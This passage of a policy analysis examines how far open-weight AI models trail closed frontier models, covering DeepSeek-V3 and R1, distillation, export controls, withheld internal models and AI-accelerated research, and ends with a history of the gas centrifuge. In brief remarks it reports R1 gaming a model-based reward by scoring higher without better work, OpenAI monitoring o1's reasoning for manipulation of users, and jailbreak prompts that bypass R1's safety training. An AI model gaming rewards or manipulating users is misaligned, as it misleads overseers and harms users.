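These estimates date a closed model from when people outside the company could use it, but its developer had it earlier. scaling01 notes from Mythos Preview's system card that Anthropic's staff had access from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, though perhaps to a different version. Counting from that date increases GLM-5.3's lag behind Mythos Preview from 143 days to 185. The delay can be much longer. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Because the delay varies so much, an analyst can't correct the public figures by adding a fixed number of weeks.

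This error is limited for a capability that is already downloadable, because the open release date is public and only the date when the closed developer first had the capability is uncertain. The leaders' current advantage is harder to measure, because a company may have a much better model that it never releases. Epoch AI leaves such models out and warns that the true gap may therefore be larger. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly caught up partly because American companies were holding back their best models.

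Outsiders can therefore establish only a minimum for the leading companies' advantage. In benefit-sharing negotiations, those companies and any government they confide in would know how much better their unreleased models were. States asked to accept restraint would have to rely on published figures or the companies' word.

### What runs on a single graphics card

The best open-weight models need a server, but smaller ones fit on a graphics card made for video games. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these smaller models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It calculated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at roughly four bits each. It then measured how far the trend for models of that size lagged the frontier trend on average.

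The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 months on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with this.

A more recent model suggests a lag near the short end of the range. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported in August that the model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored only one point below GLM-5.2. Qwen has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. yaroslavvb had found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was released in early March, so Qwen was roughly five and a half months behind the frontier, or slightly more.

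That estimate rests on one score from one index, and it is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's September report, which put the best model for a single graphics processor 23 points below the top. Qwen's 52 is only 8 points below the 60 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. Mozilla may not have counted the new Qwen model. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so the score of 20 now listed on its page *Qwen3.8 27B* can't be compared with the old 52.

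Qwen also needs a lot of time and text to do this well. Artificial Analysis recorded almost 29 minutes per task, and a home computer might take longer. Epoch's memory calculation allowed for about 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000. At that length, by Epoch's figures, a 27-billion-parameter model would need slightly more memory than an RTX 5090 has, unless the user compressed the model's working memory.

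## What did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 show about withheld capability?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the weights private and showed customers only a summary of the reasoning. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding. Anyone could download R1's weights, read its full reasoning and study a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it.

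### What OpenAI withheld

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained why it hid o1's raw reasoning from users. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. That would work only if OpenAI didn't train the model to make its reasoning more acceptable, and it didn't want customers to see the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. Competitors could have trained their own models on o1's reasoning.

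OpenAI did reveal the general approach, which was large-scale reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and the developer strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's graphs showed that o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, rose steadily with more of this training. Accuracy also rose when the model had longer to think about each question. Other developers learned that a working method existed and roughly what it involved, but not the details.

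### A base model that runs one eighteenth of itself

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a mixture-of-experts model it had released on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

Each mixture-of-experts layer contains 256 sub-networks, called experts. A router chooses 8 of them for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. It scores how well each expert suits the token and picks those with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. It also has a shared expert that processes every token.

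Without correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers that number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts the router picks, and the layer still weights their outputs by the original scores.

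DeepSeek also cut costs by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and by having chips exchange data while they were calculating. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

These figures are consistent with one another. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. To finish in the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for pretraining, each H800 would have to average about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible. Outsiders can check the number of parameters from the weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's report for the number of tokens.

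### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base version, which had only been pretrained. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning. It used problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical result and programming tasks with automatic tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes. A smaller set of rules rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.

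For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. An older method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

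Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also got longer, and it more often stopped to check its work or try another approach. DeepSeek rewarded only the results, so the model picked up these habits because they led to more correct answers.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, including ordinary writing and question answering. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

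R1's reinforcement learning depends on checking answers reliably. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used another model to score the answers, and R1 began to score higher without producing better work. DeepSeek therefore used these scores as a reward only in the last 400 steps. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to test.

### Smaller models trained on R1's outputs

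DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It started from open-weight models by Alibaba and Meta and added no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher by giving a 32-billion-parameter model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47% on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. These results are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025.

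The smallest distilled model scored 28.9% on the AIME math competition, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%, but it scored 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Distillation had given it skill at competition math without the broader knowledge of a large model.

The experiment also shows why hiding o1's reasoning made commercial sense. Training a small model on a strong model's written-out reasoning works better than putting it through long, expensive reinforcement learning. Once R1 was public, developers no longer needed o1's reasoning, because they could use R1 to generate as much as they wanted.

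### How close R1 came to o1

The table compares R1 with o1's September preview and the version dated 17 December 2024. The preview's scores come from OpenAI. DeepSeek took the December scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The test conditions therefore weren't identical for all the models.

| Test | o1-preview, September | o1, December | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
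| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 roughly matched the December model in mathematics and contest programming, where answers are easy to check, but it did much worse at editing code and recalling obscure facts.

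DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions from its training text, but it acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. It therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so most of R1's ability was genuine.

The lag depends heavily on the starting date and the test. In mathematics, R1 far exceeded the September preview and matched the December model 34 days after that model's date. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored slightly below even the preview, though R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek also released, scored 75.8%. DeepSeek had also been working on reasoning models before R1 came out. Its list of releases shows a model called R1-Lite on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1's preview, and it used an early R1 model to produce training examples for V3.

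### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.576 million covers V3's final training run. DeepSeek later reported in the Nature supplement that turning V3's base version into R1 cost another $294,000. It calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
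| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The R1 figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different type of chip, and several failed attempts. For example, reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through possible solutions as a chess program does, and gave up on both. A developer that reads the paper can avoid many of these costs.

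Neither figure includes salaries, and the R1 paper credits more than 100 people. The rental price also understates the investment needed, because a company usually can't rent 2,048 advanced chips for two months at short notice, and one that buys them pays the full price before training starts.

DeepSeek disclosed much of this. Its V3 report states that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, so it was a mistake to treat it as the cost of becoming a company that can build V3. The figure is useful for comparing one final training run with another. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of rival models at tens of millions of dollars.

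The smaller number matters more for withheld capability because it is the cost of turning an ordinary language model into one that reasons, and OpenAI had withheld its method for doing that. DeepSeek already had an ordinary model, V3, and the final runs of this step cost about 5% as much as V3 had.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek might have trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's terms of service. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reports that the company had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China. In its full statement, reproduced in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, OpenAI was more cautious about DeepSeek itself, saying it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately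 distilled" its models.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and spoke of "substantial evidence" but didn't describe any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* (2025) that OpenAI had given no specific evidence of illegal access to its secret data.

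DeepSeek told the referees during Nature's peer review that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It wrote in the supplement that V3's base version was trained only on web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It said it hadn't added such text on purpose.

Some evidence supports this answer. Customers never saw o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected it through ordinary use. V3's web data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's preview, so any OpenAI text in it came from older models. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, which was too old to have learned from o1. That model's AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The experiment shows that the method can work without o1's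 outputs, but it can't show what R1 was trained on.

DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples. R1's reasoning therefore probably came mostly from DeepSeek's own training, while V3 gained something from OpenAI's older models, at least through the web. OpenAI and Anthropic made broader accusations in February 2026, which led Just Security to conclude that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

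### What DeepSeek shared and what it kept

DeepSeek released the weights of V3, R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. R1 came with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and DeepSeek (2025) invited developers to distil it. The papers describe the formulas, the main training settings, the order of the training stages and the failures. Sun said almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times.

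DeepSeek did not release the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and it published only a sample of its questions and examples. It released code for running the model, but not the full system for training it. A developer that wanted to repeat the work would have to collect its own data, write its own training software and find the chips, though it could skip the most expensive stage by starting from V3's weights.

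The downloads also lacked the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service to catch dangerous requests and answers. In DeepSeek's tests, prompts designed to defeat R1's safety training got unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advised anyone offering the model to add a similar filter.

DeepSeek also didn't supply computing power. Its instructions for running R1 use 16 H800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting them for a year would cost about $280,000, almost as much as training R1 from V3's base version.

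### Later releases

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December, and previews of two V4 models in April 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Both have the MIT licence. DeepSeek estimated that it was about three to six months behind the leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*.

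On 31 July, 98 days after the preview, DeepSeek released an improved version of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. DeepSeek reports in its *Change Log* (2026) that it far outperformed the larger V4-Pro preview on agent tests, while using about a quarter as many parameters per token. DeepSeek released an updated V4-Pro in August, again with downloadable weights, then V4.1-Flash in September and a faster version of V4.1-Flash in October.

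### Three explanations for R1

R1's release sent the US stock market down sharply, and many commentators called it a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Some concluded that withholding AI capability doesn't work. OpenAI had kept its weights, its method and o1's reasoning secret, yet a comparable model was free to download within five months.

However, OpenAI hadn't withheld everything. By announcing o1, it revealed that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, so competitors didn't have to gamble on an unproven idea. The capability was also unusually easy to reproduce, because a computer can mark mathematics and programming answers with little computation. R1 did worse than o1 at editing code, and DeepSeek acknowledged that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. A capability that takes months of laboratory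 work to test might stay exclusive for longer. Nobody knows how quickly DeepSeek would have built R1 if OpenAI had published its method, so we can't tell from this episode how much time the secrecy gained.

R1 might instead show that American chip controls hadn't yet taken effect. The United States barred sales of the H800 to China only in 2023. If DeepSeek already had its chips by then, R1 is weak evidence of what it could have done without them. But training V3 took only 2,048 chips and less than two months. Controls would have to be very tight to deny a large company that many chips, and more efficient training reduces the number needed for the same result every year. CAISI measured an eight-month lag for V4-Pro, longer than R1's lag of just over four months. This could mean the controls have begun to work, but CAISI used different tests, and DeepSeek's own estimate shows no clear change.

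V3 itself looks mostly like ordinary progress. Google had used the mixture-of-experts design in 2020, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) finds that, in hindsight, V3's design was not unexpected. V3's training cost is also consistent with ordinary progress. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and the fall from its reported $100 million to $5.6 million is about fivefold a year, or 3.4-fold a year counting from the end of GPT-4's training. The earlier estimate for image recognition was 3.6-fold a year. The comparison is rough, because $100 million may be too high for GPT-4 and V3 was the better model.

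R1 came quickly because the new step was cheap for a company that already had a good base model and knew what to try. Falling costs can't explain the speed, since at 3.6-fold a year the price of a capability falls by only about a third in 130 days. After January 2025, many more developers were in DeepSeek's position, because they could download V3 and read how DeepSeek had trained R1.

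## What can lengthen or shorten the frontier's lead?

In 2026 the best closed models came from American companies, and most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese ones. The lag between them therefore depends on how many chips each side has, how much Chinese developers can learn from American models, and what companies on both sides choose to release.

### Computing power

A developer with more chips can train larger models and try more ideas at once. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap has been widening, with the American share reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many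 of them are less powerful, partly because of American export controls.

Those controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 the US government announced that it would tighten them. Chinese factories are unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

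Export controls also don't fully block China's access to advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. In its study of smuggling, Epoch AI also notes that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow.

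*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about 9 times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If training costs fall 2.7-fold a year, as estimated earlier for language models, the Chinese developer would need 15 months to catch up. At the 3.6-fold rate estimated for image recognition, it would need 12 months. Most measured lags are shorter, between two and eight months. Chinese developers are therefore closer to the frontier than expected from their computing power alone, unless training costs have been falling much faster than those estimates.

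RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a single training run less than a whole industry. A large company can usually gather enough chips to train one strong model. The shortage matters more when it wants to run hundreds of experiments or serve millions of customers. RAND concludes that the controls have slowed China substantially, but the measured lags can't show how much, because Chinese companies also have less money. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Some of the gap in computing power would therefore remain even if the United States lifted every control.

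### Distillation

A developer that can query a stronger model doesn't have to work out how to solve every hard problem itself. It can buy a good answer once and use it to train its own model many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is especially attractive to companies short of chips (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

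American officials believe that Chinese companies do this on a far larger scale. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. Some of the companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the American developers' regional blocks. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens their development times.

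Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of pretraining. One billion is less than 0.01% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data. But later training needs much less text, and DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. Distillation on the alleged scale could therefore greatly improve skills such as coding and reasoning, while adding little to a model's general knowledge.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with its conclusion. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 came out. At most, GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 37 days later, on 16 July. In that time, Moonshot could have improved a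 nearly finished model but probably not built one.

The US and Chinese governments discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) supports sanctions against companies that use fraud to extract data, but predicts that stopping them would slow Chinese progress rather than end it.

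Nobody has published a measurement that would settle how much distillation shortens the lag, such as a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without American models' outputs. Such a comparison should first look at specific skills rather than overall scores, because copying answers helps only with what the teacher model can already do. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation can shorten the lag, but a company that did nothing else would always remain behind.

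American developers can make distillation harder. The agencies advise them to look for accounts with unusual usage, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures are unreliable because a distiller's questions can look like an ordinary customer's. Fedasiuk considers an outright ban unenforceable for the same reason.

### Keeping models inside the company

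Outsiders can't distil a model that they can't use, and the US government has shown that it can restrict access even to an American company's models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal kept distillers away for only 19 days, until 1 July, and ordinary customers lost access for just as long.

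Companies also hold models back by choice. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

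Published lags leave out the time before a model's release, so holding models back can lengthen the real lag without changing the measured one. If a company never released a model, its competitors would probably take longer to reach the same level because they couldn't use the model's outputs.

While a company withheld a model, other countries would get none of its benefits. The company could still use the model for its own research, so its lead might grow. But withholding a model doesn't protect it from theft. Parrack warns that a state could erase much of the American lead overnight by copying a model's weights or a company's methods, and that leading developers aren't on course to secure themselves against such an attacker.

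### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much this helps. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

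The main evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is that scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

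Faster progress at one company widens its lead only if its competitors don't speed up as well. Suppose open-weight developers are four months behind when the leaders double their pace, and the open-weight developers don't speed up. The lag stays at four months for the next four months, because open models are still reaching levels that the leaders reached before they sped up. After that, it grows by half a month every month.

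If this had happened in October 2025, the lag would have been about eight and a half months by November 2026. Raschka measured a lag of only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month. Even if his index overstates open models' capabilities, their developers have probably sped up too. Some use American tools to work faster. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and analyse its own software.

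The leaders may still benefit more in future, since AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Parrack estimates that an American developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one can do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. This is roughly the square root of 3.5, so each additional chip helps less than the one before. By the arithmetic above, this advantage would add almost six months to the lag every year.

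Secrecy could also lengthen the lead. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Such secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how large the lead is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. METR published the review almost four months later.

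### Why companies publish weights

All these factors affect how soon another developer can match a closed model. That developer then has to decide whether to let anyone download its model.

A company that gives away an expensive model needs to earn money in other ways. According to Epoch AI, China's leading AI companies do so through consumer apps, paid access to models, services for businesses and governments, licence fees, cloud computing and advertising. Free weights can attract customers for several of these, particularly when American competitors are better known. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

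Publishing model weights suits a company that is behind. A company with the best model could charge for exclusive access to it, so Chinese developers might stop publishing if they took the lead or needed more revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in an open model's list price. Other hosts can undercut such an increase when the weights are public. Safety concerns could also lead developers to withhold weights, as they did when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks.

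If Chinese companies stopped publishing open-weight models, American companies would still publish some. Mozilla reports that a major US laboratory returned to open weights in the late summer of 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. That gap is a rough measure of how much Chinese companies currently shorten the frontier's lead over open-weight models.

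The argument in Washington has been mainly about whether Americans should use these models. Fedasiuk describes one camp that wants to restrict or ban Chinese models on American infrastructure for security reasons, and another, led by software engineers who rely on them, that objects to the cost. American developers also build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated and rejected a ban on open models.

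A US ban on open weights would do little to lengthen the lag for other countries. It could stop American companies from publishing weights, but the best open models are Chinese, and people elsewhere could still download them. Sanctions might do more if they deprived Chinese developers of enough revenue or computing power to slow their work.

### What a lag of several years would take

Even if nobody ever released a better open-weight model than today's, a four-month lag would take two years and eight months to grow to three years. The table shows how long it would take if open developers kept improving, but always more slowly than the leaders.

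| Leaders' pace relative to open developers | Years until the lag is 1 year | Years until it is 2 years | Years until it is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 2.7 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Open models stop improving | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

To sustain a three-year lag through computing power alone, the leaders would need about 20 to 47 times as much as the best developer that publishes its weights, if the cost of a given capability falls between 2.7-fold and 3.6-fold a year. The current ratio between individual companies is about 3.5 to 1. It would probably reach 20 to 1 only if the United States stopped most smuggling and foreign rental of chips and China's own chipmakers kept falling behind.

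The leaders would also have to block distillation, most likely by not selling access to their best models, and protect their weights and methods from foreign intelligence services. Every other company that could catch up would have to keep its own weights private. The United States can influence some of these conditions through chip sales and orders like the one in June. But a single capable company in any country could shorten the lag for everyone by publishing its weights.

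## Why did the gas centrifuge take decades to spread?

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes. It can help make reactor fuel or the explosive material for a bomb. American scientists first separated uranium isotopes with one in 1941. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises the work of R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy researcher, who counted at least twenty countries that had built or acquired the technology by 2012. It spread slowly partly because the machine was hard to build at first. The United States also abandoned it for more than a decade, governments kept the better designs secret, and most countries that could have built centrifuges had little reason to.

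### Separating uranium by weight

Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons material usually has more than 90%. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to exploit their difference in weight, which is only about 1%.

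A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a gas that contains it (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). The spinning presses the heavier molecules towards the wall more strongly than the lighter ones, much as a dairy separator divides milk from cream. One stream leaves with slightly more uranium-235 than the original gas, and another leaves with slightly less.

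A single centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only a little and handles very little gas, so operators link many of them in a cascade. Connecting machines in series enriches the gas further at each step, and connecting them in parallel lets the plant process more gas.

The same plant can make fuel or weapons material because making fuel already removes most of the unwanted uranium. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant that makes 4% fuel removes about 825 of the other atoms. It would have to remove only about 167 more to reach the 90% used in weapons. Wood and colleagues warn that the owner of a fuel plant could start making weapons material within days, possibly before other governments had time to respond. A plant built to supply one commercial reactor could produce enough material for dozens of weapons a year.

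### A machine the Manhattan Project abandoned

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, first separated isotopes in a centrifuge in 1934, using chlorine. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* credits him and his colleagues with the first known separation of uranium isotopes by this method, in 1941. That year the American bomb programme, soon to become the Manhattan Project, gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, a rival method that forces gas through porous barriers.

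Beams' machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944. It relied heavily on gaseous diffusion instead, which required a huge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (Kemp, quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Because gaseous diffusion worked, the United States saw little reason to return to centrifuges after the war.

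The Soviet Union kept trying, with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, worked under the physicist Max Steenbeck from 1946. Progress was slow at first, and a returned prisoner told American intelligence that one of the Germans there had doubted centrifuges would ever work on an industrial scale. But by the early 1950s Zippe and his colleagues had built a simple machine that ran reliably.

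According to Kemp, their improvements relied on engineering that mostly dated from around 1900. He concludes that the Manhattan Project could have built a working centrifuge with the technology of its day, but that Beams never developed his design far enough. Wellerstein calls this a bold conclusion. If it is right, about a decade of the delay came from one laboratory's failure and the American decision not to revisit the centrifuge.

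The Soviets released Zippe in 1956. From 1958 to 1960 he worked with Beams in Virginia, where he reproduced the Soviet machine for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. The work was apparently unclassified, and Zippe's progress reports included diagrams and photographs of the centrifuge.

### Secrecy after 1960

In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a company in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied, and American officials had the sale blocked (Burr, 2015). But West Germany soon regained control of its own trade, and Brazil got the machines a few years later. By 1960 a State Department expert considered them slightly obsolete.

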